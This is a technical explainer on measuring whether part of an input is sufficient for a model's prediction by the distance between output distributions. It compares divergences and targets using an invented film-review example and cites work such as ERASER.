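# Measuring whether part of an input is sufficient for a model's prediction, by the distance between output distributions

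## What does it mean for part of an input to be enough for a prediction?

An input explanation identifies the part of an input, such as a few words of a review or a patch of pixels in an X-ray, that accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model. A simple way to check such an explanation is to show the model only that part. If the model still makes the same prediction with high confidence, the part was enough, and researchers call it *sufficient*.

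People act on these explanations, so it matters whether they are right about the model. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, lenders who refuse a loan must by law tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses those notices as its case study. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model behaves on the input being explained. Sufficiency is one way to measure faithfulness.

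### From the full input to the masked input

A classifier computes one score for each class it can choose. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model that sorts film reviews into positive, neutral and negative might give one review scores of 2.77, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 16, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, and dividing each by 20 gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. This list of probabilities, one for every class, is the model's *output distribution* for that input. A language model's output distribution has a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of each class.

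The *target class* is the class whose prediction we want to explain, usually the one with the highest probability on the full input. For this review it is "positive", and it stays fixed when the input changes.

Suppose the review is "The plot drags a little, but the acting is superb." A *candidate explanation* is any subset of the input's parts that someone proposes as the basis of the prediction, such as the single word "superb". To test this candidate, we keep "superb" and hide the other words. Few models can accept an input with missing parts, so we usually replace each hidden part with a mask token, an average value or some other stand-in. The result is the *masked input*. The table gives the model's output distribution for the full review, for three candidates and for the review with every word hidden. The numbers are invented.

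| What the model sees | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A = {superb} | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| B = {acting, superb} | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| C = {plot, acting, superb} | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Everything hidden | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Candidate B makes the model more confident than the full review does. That can happen when some of the hidden words, such as "drags", lower the probability of the predicted class. A classifier has an output distribution even for an input without content, because softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the bottom row, that distribution leans slightly towards "positive".

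The whole test fits in one sentence: hide everything outside the candidate, run the model on what is left, measure how far the resulting output distribution lies from a target, and count the candidate as sufficient if that distance is at most a chosen tolerance ε (epsilon). In symbols, write *S* for the candidate, $x_S$ for the masked input, $p(x_S)$ for the output distribution on it and *q* for the target. Then *S* is sufficient when

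$$D(p(x_S), q) \le \varepsilon,$$

where *D* is some measure of distance between two distributions. The target is often the distribution with probability 1 on the target class and 0 on the others; the main alternative is the model's own output on the full input.

The probabilities differ between the rows of the table, but "positive" is the top class in every row, including the last, where the candidate is empty. Checking only whether the top class stays the same would be easier, but it would count the empty candidate as enough for the prediction.

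### Sufficient and necessary

A subset is *necessary* if hiding only that subset destroys the prediction. The test for sufficiency does the opposite, keeping the subset and hiding everything else. A subset can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa.

A longer review might call the acting superb in its first line and the film a masterpiece in its last. Either word alone might be enough for the model to predict that the review is positive. If so, "superb" is sufficient, but hiding it changes the prediction little because "masterpiece" remains.

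Part of an input can also be necessary without being sufficient. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a college-admission classifier that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of an earlier application, high grades or work experience. One applicant, Greg, passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. The exam and the earlier application are together enough to admit him regardless of his other features, and so are the exam and the work experience. Both pairs include the exam, which is necessary because the classifier would have rejected Greg if he had failed it. Passing the exam is not sufficient, because the classifier rejects a first-time applicant who passed but has low grades and no work experience.

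Sufficiency and necessity can both come in degrees. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines them for a model with a single numerical output. A subset of the input is ε-sufficient if the average output stays within ε of the original when the subset is fixed and the rest takes random values. It is ε-necessary if hiding it brings the average output within ε of what it would be with the whole input hidden.

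The paper also proves that a sufficient subset and a necessary one must share at least one feature if the original output and the baseline are more than 2ε apart and the sufficient subset stays sufficient whatever features are added to it. If the two subsets shared no features, hiding the necessary one would leave the sufficient one visible. The output would then have to be within ε of both the original output and the baseline, which is impossible when those two are more than 2ε apart. For example, in the review with two words of praise, the necessary subset is the pair "superb" and "masterpiece", which contains each of the sufficient words.

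Shanklin and colleagues show that a sufficiency score and a necessity-type score can rank the same two explanations of the same output in reverse order. An auditor who reports only one score can therefore affect which explanation looks better. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, interprets the two scores together for this reason. When a model cites its evidence in English for a text in another language, the paper treats rising sufficiency with falling necessity as a sign that the model is summarizing the text rather than identifying the words that drove its prediction.

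### Where the idea came from

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) traces the long-standing philosophical concepts of necessity and sufficiency through logic, probability and theories of causation, and applies them to machine learning. It defines the sufficiency of a factor as the probability that the model makes the prediction when the factor is present. It defines necessity as the probability that the factor is present when the model makes the prediction. Necessity in this sense measures coverage, which is different from measuring how the output changes when the factor is hidden.

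The practice of hiding part of the input came from a broad family of explanation methods. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counted 26 methods that simulate removing features and record the effect on the model. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they record, and how they summarise the result. Many give every feature a score, whereas a sufficiency test gives a single result for a whole subset and so accounts for words that matter only in combination.

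In 2018 two groups used the sufficient subset as the explanation. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, looked for the smallest subset of features that, when fixed, guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. Darwiche and Hirth later named such a subset a *sufficient reason*, and Greg's two pairs are examples. The guarantee is strict, but the method must first translate the classifier into a diagram of simple feature tests. Shih and colleagues prove that this translation is NP-hard (in practice, intractable in the worst case) even for naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers.

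Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replaced the guarantee over all values with a weaker requirement. They mask the hidden features once, with average values, and require only that the model's score for the decision stay at or above a threshold. The smallest subset that meets this requirement is a *sufficient input subset*, which they look for by masking features one at a time. With a threshold of 0.70 on the probability of "positive", candidates A, B and C all pass, and the fully hidden review fails. A is also a *minimal sufficient subset*, one that passes while none of its proper subsets does, because its only proper subset is the empty one. B and C are not minimal, since both contain A.

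If even the fully masked input reaches the threshold, Carter and colleagues return no explanation. They reason that the model would make that decision by default, so it is hard to say what in this input is responsible. They did not start from necessity because searching for a small subset whose omission flips the decision can turn up adversarial artifacts, odd patterns that happen to disrupt the model, and the result still depends heavily on the rest of the input.

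For text, most later work cites the measure from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. Its sufficiency score is the probability of the predicted class given the full text minus its probability given only the selected passage, or *rationale*, so a low score is good. A companion score, comprehensiveness, measures whether the rationale is necessary. It instead subtracts the probability given the text without the rationale, so a high score is good. DeYoung and colleagues credit earlier research for both ideas and call their metrics a starting point.

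In their experiments on film reviews, they kept between 1% and 50% of the words, in order of importance, and averaged the loss of probability. The average loss was 0.093 when they ordered the words with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single input, and 0.330 when they ordered them randomly. The model's attention weights did about as well as LIME, at 0.097, and agreed better with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). LIME did better on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). A passage that looks like good evidence to a reader may not be what the model relied on, and sufficiency measures only the effect on the model's prediction.

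### One idea under several names

The measure has no single standard name, and "sufficiency" does not always mean the same quantity. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it is the share of cases in which the predicted label stays the same when the model sees only the most important parts of the input. Even the fully hidden review would pass that check. *Lost in Interpretation* reports sufficiency so that higher is better, the opposite of the convention in *ERASER*. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) includes "soft" versions among the metrics it uses to compare explanations of sentences about men and women. These mask part of each word's numerical representation, with the amount depending on the word's importance score, whereas the ordinary version deletes whole words.

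Other papers use the idea without the word. Carter and colleagues track the score of the target class. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a model to pick out its own sufficient subsets. They penalise it with the cross-entropy between its output on the masked input and the class it predicted on the full input. This "faithfulness loss" depends only on the probability of the target class. Because they count a subset as sufficient when the predicted class stays the same, the full input always qualifies, so they need a second penalty to keep the subsets small.

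*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to using a distance between whole distributions. It defines a good explanation method as one that minimises the total variation distance between the class probabilities given the full input and those given the masked input, within a limit on the size of the explanation. The true probabilities are rarely available, so researchers use substitutes. Work on graphs uses Fid⁻, the loss of accuracy when the model sees only the explanation. For images, researchers use "least relevant first", which removes the least important pixels before the others. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors write "fidelity" or "completeness" where others write "faithfulness". For language models, *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measures a "minimal context length", the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model confidently predicts the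 correct next token.

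## How is the distance from a confident target calculated?

The confident target is a one-hot distribution, with probability 1 on the target class and 0 on every other class. Most common distances from it can be calculated from $p$ alone, where $p$ is the probability of the target class on the masked input. More generally, $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ on that input. For candidate A in the film review, the word "superb" alone, the output distribution is (0.78, 0.12, 0.10), so $p$ is 0.78.

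### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. On the target class the difference is $1-p$. On the other classes the target has zeros, so the differences are just the model's probabilities, which also add up to $1-p$:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-p) + (1-p)\big] = 1-p$$

For candidate A, the total variation distance is ½(0.22 + 0.12 + 0.10) = 0.22. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to the target class to make the model certain, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For any one input, the sufficiency score in *ERASER* differs from this distance only by a constant. A's score is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, which equals A's distance minus the full review's (0.22 − 0.20).

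The same formula appears in research on training with mislabelled examples, where the label serves as the confident target. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) omit the factor of one half and call the result, $2-2p$, mean absolute error.

### KL divergence

KL divergence multiplies each probability in one distribution by the logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding probability in the other, and adds up the results. Starting from the target $q$, only the target class contributes, because every other class has a weight of 0:

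$$KL(q \,\|\, p) = 1 \cdot \ln\frac{1}{p} = -\ln p$$

This is also the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, a measure of how uncertain the target is. A one-hot target has zero entropy, so the two are equal.

When $p$ is close to 1, $-\ln p$ is close to $1-p$. Candidate B, with $p$ = 0.93, scores 0.073 using $-\ln p$ and 0.07 using $1-p$. As $p$ approaches 0, however, $-\ln p$ grows without limit. Some models assign a probability of exactly 0, so programmers often set a minimum value for $p$. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts rules from collections of decision trees, uses a minimum of $10^{-15}$, which limits the score for any single case to about 34.5.

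KL divergence is not symmetric, and the other direction is useless here. With the model's output as the first distribution, every non-target class contributes $p_i \ln(p_i/0)$, which is infinite unless $p_i$ is 0. Softmax gives every class some probability, so the sum is always infinite. Replacing the target's zeros with a tiny number makes the sum finite, but its value then depends mostly on the number chosen. For example, candidate A scores 6.9 with $10^{-15}$ and 2.4 with $10^{-6}$.

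### Hellinger distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. Its square is half the sum of the squared differences between them. The target class contributes $(1-\sqrt{p})^2$, and the other classes contribute their probabilities, which again add up to $1-p$:

$$H^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 2\sqrt{p} + p) + (1-p)\big] = 1-\sqrt{p}, \qquad H = \sqrt{1-\sqrt{p}}$$

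Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, $m$. In $m$ the target class has probability $(1+p)/2$ and every other class has $p_i/2$. The divergence is the mean of two KL divergences, one from the target to $m$ and one from the output to $m$:

$$KL(q \,\|\, m) = \ln\frac{2}{1+p}, \qquad KL(p \,\|\, m) = p\ln\frac{2p}{1+p} + (1-p)\ln 2$$

The last term is simple because the output gives each non-target class exactly twice its probability in $m$. It therefore makes no difference how those classes share the remaining $1-p$. The mean of the two is

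$$JS = \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p\ln p - (1+p)\ln(1+p)\big],$$

which falls from ln 2 (about 0.693) when $p$ = 0 to 0 when $p$ = 1. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) adds that its square root is a true metric, so the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a route through a third.

The table applies all four formulas to the film review, along with Euclidean distance, which works differently.

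| What the model sees | $p$ | Total variation | $-\ln p$ | Hellinger | Jensen–Shannon | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.255 |
| A = {superb} | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.248 | 0.342 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| B = {acting, superb} | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.073 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.088 |
| C = {plot, acting, superb} | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.094 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.112 |
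| Everything hidden | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.916 | 0.606 | 0.274 | 0.738 |

### Why the finite measures rank candidates identically

It is no coincidence that these formulas contain only $p$. Total variation, KL, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon all belong to a family called *f-divergences*, which Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, use to train one model on another's outputs. Each member has its own convex function $f$, with $f(1)=0$. To compute the divergence from the target to the output, apply $f$ to the ratio $q_i/p_i$ for each class and average the results, weighting each class by $p_i$. For every non-target class the ratio is 0, whatever $p_i$ is, so

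$$D_f = p\,f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,f(0).$$

Setting $f(x)=\tfrac12|x-1|$ gives $1-p$, and $f(x)=x\ln x$ gives $-\ln p$. The useless direction of KL corresponds to $f(x)=-\ln x$, for which $f(0)$ is infinite.

Each of the finite measures falls steadily as $p$ rises, so for one input and one target class they all rank the candidates in the same order, here B, C, A and then the fully hidden review. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria *rank-non-equivalent* if they can favor opposite explanations of the same output, which no two of these measures can do. The measures differ only in scale, so any ε on one has an exact counterpart on another.

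A high $p$ does not guarantee that the target class is the most probable one. In *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024) compare the outputs (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) and (0.51, 0.49, 0) when the second class is correct. By every measure in the table, the second output is closer to the target, because 0.49 is more than 0.34, even though its top class is wrong. Ahmadian et al. think a score should always favour correct classifications, so they add a penalty for wrong ones. In a sufficiency test, a small enough ε excludes both outputs.

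### Averages over many inputs

The agreement ends when researchers average over many inputs to compare explanation methods. Suppose one method finds subsets with $p = 0.80$ for all ten reviews in a test, while another finds subsets with $p = 0.95$ for nine of them but $0.001$ for the tenth.

| Average distance over ten reviews | Total variation | $-\ln p$ | Hellinger | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
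| First method (0.80 on all ten) | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| Second method (0.95 on nine, 0.001 on one) | 0.145 | 0.737 | 0.242 | 0.085 |

The second method has the lower average under total variation and Hellinger distance, and the first does under the other two. With $-\ln p$, the one failure accounts for 94% of the second method's total, whereas with total variation a failure can add at most 1. Squaring the Hellinger distance before averaging reverses the Hellinger result, giving 0.106 for the first method and 0.120 for the second. An average is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used. The choice of distance depends on whether one complete failure should outweigh nine good explanations.

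Zhang and Sabuncu connect the two extremes with the formula $(1-p^r)/r$. It equals $1-p$ when $r$ = 1 and approaches $-\ln p$ as $r$ approaches 0, so lowering $r$ gives more weight to the cases with the lowest $p$. At $r$ = ½ it is twice the squared Hellinger distance. Englesson and Azizpour (2021) prove in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* that a weighted version of Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same two endpoints.

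### The Euclidean exception

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Its square is

$$E^2 = (1-p)^2 + \sum_{i \ne t} p_i^2,$$

where $t$ is the target class. Forecasters know this square as the Brier score. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, write it as $\lVert p\rVert^2 + 1 - 2p$, where the first term is the sum of all the squared probabilities. That term depends on how the non-target classes share what is left, and squaring penalises a share that sits in one place.

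Euclidean distance can favor a candidate that leaves the model less sure of the target class. For example, take the outputs (0.78, 0.11, 0.11) and (0.80, 0.20, 0), with the first class as the target. The second output has the higher $p$ and scores better on every finite measure above, but its Euclidean distance is √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.283, which is larger than the first output's √(0.0484 + 0.0121 + 0.0121) = 0.269.

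The reversal is limited. With $K$ classes, the distance is smallest when the other classes share the remaining probability, $1-p$, equally, and largest when one class takes all of it. The smallest distance is $(1-p)\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$ and the largest is $(1-p)\sqrt{2}$. With two classes these are equal, so the reversal can't happen. With three, a candidate can be closer to the target than its rival even with up to 15% more remaining probability, and with a thousand classes the limit is about 41%.

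The test is for checking whether the candidate is enough for the target class, and a measure that depends on $p$ alone does this more directly than Euclidean distance. The Euclidean ranking still has some justification, because the target class leads the runner-up by 0.67 in the first output and by only 0.60 in the second.

In forecasting research, a score is *local* if it depends only on the probability assigned to what actually happened. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that, with more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only local score that is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. The score $1-p$ is local but not proper, since someone who thinks rain is 60% likely would do best on average by reporting 100%. Whether a score is proper matters when it is used to train a model's probabilities,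 but much less in a sufficiency test, where the model is fixed.

### Softened targets

A softened target puts $1-\eta$ on the target class, where η (eta) is a small number, and divides η equally among the other classes. Zhang and Sabuncu use a distribution of this shape to describe labels that are wrong at random with probability η. With three classes and η = 0.10, the target is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). It has no zeros, so KL divergence is finite in both directions. The KL divergence from candidate A's output to this target is 0.063.

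Softening also changes the ideal output to the softened target itself, so being more confident than the target increases a candidate's distance. B's output, (0.93, 0.05, 0.02), has a total variation distance of 0.03 from the softened target, while C's, (0.91, 0.06, 0.03), has a distance of 0.02. C therefore now ranks above B, although it includes the unnecessary word "plot" and has a lower $p$. As with Euclidean distance, $p$ alone no longer determines the result. A softened target suits a researcher who regards confidence above $1-\eta$ as a fault, but the researcher must then justify the value of η. Using the model's original output as the target avoids that choice but requires others.

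### The predicted label and the true label

The target class is the one the model predicts, even though many datasets also provide a true label. The two usually agree, but when they differ, using the true label would test the model's accuracy rather than the explanation.

Suppose human annotators had marked the film review as neutral. The total variation distance from a confident "neutral" is 0.88 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.94 for C and 0.65 for the fully hidden review. This order is the reverse of the earlier one, and the fully hidden review, which contains no words, ranks as the best explanation. Hiding everything brings the model closer to the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the model answered "positive".

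Zheng and colleagues compute their fidelity scores with the dataset's labels, and note that the scores can be negative when masking makes the model more accurate. *GInX-Eval* (2023), a study of models that classify graphs, also uses the true label in its fidelity scores, to capture how well an explanation reproduces "the natural phenomenon". That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know which part of a molecule makes it toxic, but it is a different aim from explaining the model.

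There can be a practical reason to use the true label during training. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier together with a component that selects its rationales, and compute the losses with the true label because the predicted one is "a moving target during training". Bassan and colleagues also use the true label in training, but only in the loss on the full input, not in their faithfulness loss.

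### Distances as losses for fitting a mask

So far, we have used the distance to grade a given candidate. A program can also use it to search for one, by adjusting a mask step by step in whatever direction reduces the distance. $-\ln p$ has a clear advantage over $1-p$ for this search, even though both rank candidates identically.

The advantage of $-\ln p$ over $1-p$ is its steeper slope when $p$ is small. When the score of the target class rises slightly, softmax raises $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, so the slope of $1-p$ is $-p(1-p)$ and that of $-\ln p$ is $-(1-p)$. For a poor starting mask with $p$ = 0.01, these are about −0.01 and −0.99, so $-\ln p$ gives the program a strong indication of how to improve, while $1-p$ gives it almost none.

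Zhang and Sabuncu saw a similar effect when training an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With mean absolute error, the best accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.29%, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) still describe mean absolute error as robust to wrong labels but hard to optimise, and propose a new compromise between the two losses.

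Researchers who fit masks have therefore tended to use cross-entropy. One method in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* is Gradient Search, which adjusts a score for each word of a text to minimise the cross-entropy between the model's original prediction and its output on the masked text. A penalty pushes the search towards keeping about 5% of the words.

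*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) combines cross-entropy with KL divergence. The method trains a small network to produce a mask for an image while the classifier stays fixed. One loss is $-\ln p$ for the class predicted on the full image, and another is the KL divergence from the original output to the output on the masked image. Further terms match the classifier's internal activations, keep the mask small and preserve the prediction when random values replace the background. The method also has a "total variation loss", which keeps the mask smooth by penalising differences between its neighbouring pixels and is unrelated to total variation distance.

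One of the two output losses is lowest when the model is certain, and the other when it is exactly as confident as before. With equal weights, their sum is lowest at the midpoint between the confident target and the original output. For the film review, that midpoint is (0.90, 0.075, 0.025), so combining the losses works like softening the target.

Suhail and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. For a picture of an Entlebucher dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the classifier was more confident than on the full picture. They attribute this to the removal of irrelevant background, though the cross-entropy term also directly favors higher confidence. For a picture of an otter, about 2% of the pixels were enough to preserve the label. These results are for individual pictures, so they show that such small masks exist but not how often the method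 finds them.

Because the losses use the predicted class, the method can also explain wrong predictions. In one example, the classifier mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paint brush, and the mask selected the decorative print on the seat.

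## Should the target be full confidence or the model's original output?

A fully confident target tests whether a candidate is enough to make the model confident in the target class. Using the original output instead tests whether the candidate is enough to reproduce the prediction, including any uncertainty. The model gives "positive" a probability of only 0.80 on the full film review, so a candidate can pass one test and fail the other.

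### The definition of ε-sufficiency

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, by Bharti, Yi and Sulam, uses the original output as the target. The paper first defines the model's average output when the candidate stays fixed and everything else varies:

$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{S^c} \sim \mathcal{V}}\big[f(x_S, X_{S^c})\big]$$

The subset *S* is then ε-sufficient if

$$\rho\big(f(x), f_S(x)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

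The symbols have the following meanings:

- $f$ is the model, which here outputs a single number, such as the probability of one class. $f(x)$ is its output on the full input $x$.
- $S$ is the candidate, and $x_S$ contains the values of its features. In this formula $x_S$ does not include anything in place of the hidden features.
- $S^c$ is the set of all the other features, and $X_{S^c}$ contains random values for them. These come from a reference distribution $\mathcal{V}$, which acts as the fill-in rule.
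- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those random values.
- $\rho$ (rho) is a metric, which here measures the distance between two numbers. In the paper's experiments on tables of data, it is the absolute difference.
- $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, which can be zero or more.

The outputs are averaged before they are compared with the original, which can hide large changes. Suppose the original output is 0.80, and the model outputs 0.60 with one set of random values and 1.00 with another. The average is 0.80, so the distance is 0, although each output differs from the original by 0.20. The *prediction gap on unimportant features*, one of the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare, instead averages the absolute changes in output when features outside the explanation are perturbed, which gives 0.20 here.

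To apply the definition to a classifier with several classes, we can either let $f$ be the probability of the target class or replace ρ with a distance between whole distributions. The first option gives candidates A, B and C distances of 0.02, 0.13 and 0.11. With total variation distance, the second gives A a distance of ½(0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05) = 0.05, because "superb" alone also moves some probability from "neutral" to "negative". The distances for B and C stay the same because "positive" is the only class that gains probability in either case.

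### A film review on which the targets disagree

The table compares total variation distances from the two targets, with ε = 0.10.

| What the model sees | Distance from confident target | Result | Distance from original output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.20 | Fail | 0 | Pass |
| A = {superb} | 0.22 | Fail | 0.05 | Pass |
| B = {acting, superb} | 0.07 | Pass | 0.13 | Fail |
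| C = {plot, acting, superb} | 0.09 | Pass | 0.11 | Fail |
| Everything hidden | 0.60 | Fail | 0.40 | Fail |

Only A passes when the target is the original output, and only B and C pass when the target is full confidence. The ranking also reverses, from A, C, B with the original output to B, C, A with full confidence. B fails to match the original output because it makes the model too confident, not because it lacks evidence for "positive".

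If the target is the model's original output, the full review always passes, because the distance between that output and itself is 0. A search with this target therefore always has at least one subset to return. With full confidence as the target, the full review fails in this example, and for some inputs every subset fails.

### How far apart the two results can be

The disagreement has a limit, which follows from the triangle inequality: a direct route is never longer than a detour. Write $c$ for the output distribution on the candidate's masked input, $o$ for the original output and $q$ for the confident target. For each class $i$,

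$$|c_i - q_i| \le |c_i - o_i| + |o_i - q_i|.$$

Adding up these inequalities over all classes and halving the result gives

$$TV(c,q) \le TV(c,o) + TV(o,q).$$

The last term is $1-p_0$, where $p_0$ is the probability of the target class on the full input. The same argument for the route from $c$ to $o$ through $q$ gives $TV(c,o) \le TV(c,q) + (1-p_0)$. Together, the two inequalities mean that

$$\big|\,TV(c,q) - TV(c,o)\,\big| \le 1-p_0.$$

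The two distances can therefore differ by at most the model's uncertainty about the target class on the full input. For the film review, this limit is 0.20. The distances differ by 0.17 for A, 0.06 for B, 0.02 for C, and the full 0.20 when the whole review is hidden. If the model had been 99% sure, they could have differed by at most 0.01, so the choice of target would hardly have mattered.

The triangle inequality also shows when no candidate can pass both tests. The distance from $o$ to $q$ is $1-p_0$, so $1-p_0 \le TV(o,c) + TV(c,q)$. If a candidate passes both tests, each distance in the sum is at most ε, so $1-p_0$ is at most 2ε. For the film review with ε = 0.10, a candidate passes both tests only if it gives "positive" a probability of exactly 0.90. For a prediction with $p_0$ = 0.60, no candidate can pass both tests unless ε is at least 0.20.

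A similar limit holds for Hellinger distance, Euclidean distance and the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence, with the distance between the two targets in place of $1-p_0$. It does not hold for KL divergence. The divergence from the confident target to the original output is 0.223, and the divergence from the original output to the output on the fully hidden review is 0.347. These sum to 0.570, but the divergence directly from the confident target to the output on the fully hidden review is 0.916.

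### Negative scores in ERASER

The sufficiency score in *ERASER* is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the input is reduced to the passage, so it is negative when the passage makes the model more confident. Candidate B scores 0.80 − 0.93 = −0.13 and C scores −0.11. Lower is better, so B ranks first, as it does with the confident target. The score includes the original probability but does not reward staying close to it. Shanklin and colleagues describe it as rewarding a high score for the original class, whereas the prediction gap on unimportant features penalises changes in either direction.

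If negative values count as good, a passage that makes the model more confident scores better than one that reproduces the original probability. Negative values can also hide failures in an average by canceling positive ones. If one passage raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.90 and another lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60, the scores are −0.30 and 0.30. They average to 0, the same as if both passages had reproduced the original probability.

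Negative averages occur in practice. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues report an average of −0.154 when LIME ordered the words and 0.005 when the order was random. LIME evidently found words that pushed the model towards its answer. On Evidence Inference, a set of clinical-trial reports, all four word orderings had negative averages, including the random one (−0.026), so a negative score is not enough to show that a method chose its words well. The models also performed poorly on both datasets, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) below 0.5.

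DeYoung and colleagues call a negative comprehensiveness score counter-intuitive, because removing the supposed evidence made the model more confident. They give no such warning about negative sufficiency scores. Dhaini and colleagues use the same sufficiency formula and say that its values lie between 0 and 1, although they can be as low as −1.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, replace negative values with zero, then subtract the result from 1 so that higher is better. They argue that sufficiency should not exceed 1 however good the passage is, and report similar overall patterns when they keep negative values. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use the same rule. The table shows how the treatment of negative values affects the scores before any subtraction from 1.

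| What the model sees | Signed drop (*ERASER*) | Drop with negatives set to 0 | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = {superb} | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B = {acting, superb} | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| C = {plot, acting, superb} | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Everything hidden | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Setting negative values to zero stops gains from cancelling losses in an average, but it makes B and C tie, and both still score better than A. Only the absolute change counts extra confidence as a departure from the original prediction.

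Some researchers use a one-sided threshold instead. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps some regions of an image, blurs the rest, and requires the class score to stay at or above 90% of its original value. For the film review, the threshold would be 0.72, which A, B and C all exceed. This rule suits someone who wants to know whether the evidence for a class survives and does not mind if the model becomes more confident.

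### The case for the original output

The main advantage of using the original output as the target is that it preserves uncertainty between classes. Suppose a model assigns a scan a probability of 0.55 for a tumour, 0.40 for a cyst and 0.05 for healthy tissue. If part of the scan gives the output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), that output is only 0.10 from the full-confidence target, but 0.35 from the original output. That part may show why the model gave a tumour the highest probability, but not why it gave a cyst 0.40. A doctor may need both explanations to decide what to do next.

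The distance from the confident target also doesn't depend on which class comes second. If a candidate's output is (0.55, 0.05, 0.40), its distance from the confident target is 0.45, the same as for the full scan. Its distance from the original output is again 0.35, because that much probability has moved from a cyst to nothing being wrong.

However, reproducing the original output exactly can make an explanation much larger. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) tested three image classifiers with ReX, a program that ranks pixels by their influence on the label. The subsets ReX found averaged about 4% of the image when they only had to preserve the label, and about 53% when they had to be both sufficient and necessary and also match the original confidence to four decimal places. Some of that increase comes from requiring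 necessity rather than from matching the confidence.

Their method matches the original confidence by adding what they call *adjustment pixels*. If a subset makes the classifier too confident, the method adds pixels with little or no influence on the label until the confidence falls to its original level. In one example, a classifier mislabelled a picture as an ox. Given only the adjustment pixels from that picture, it output the label "picket fence". Such pixels may help to explain the exact confidence, but they are poor evidence for the label. A tolerance above zero reduces the need for them.

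A candidate's output can also be close to the original output for the wrong reason. Candidate A's is close because "superb" alone is weaker evidence than "acting" and "superb" together. In the full review, words such as "drags" lower the probability, but A contains none of them.

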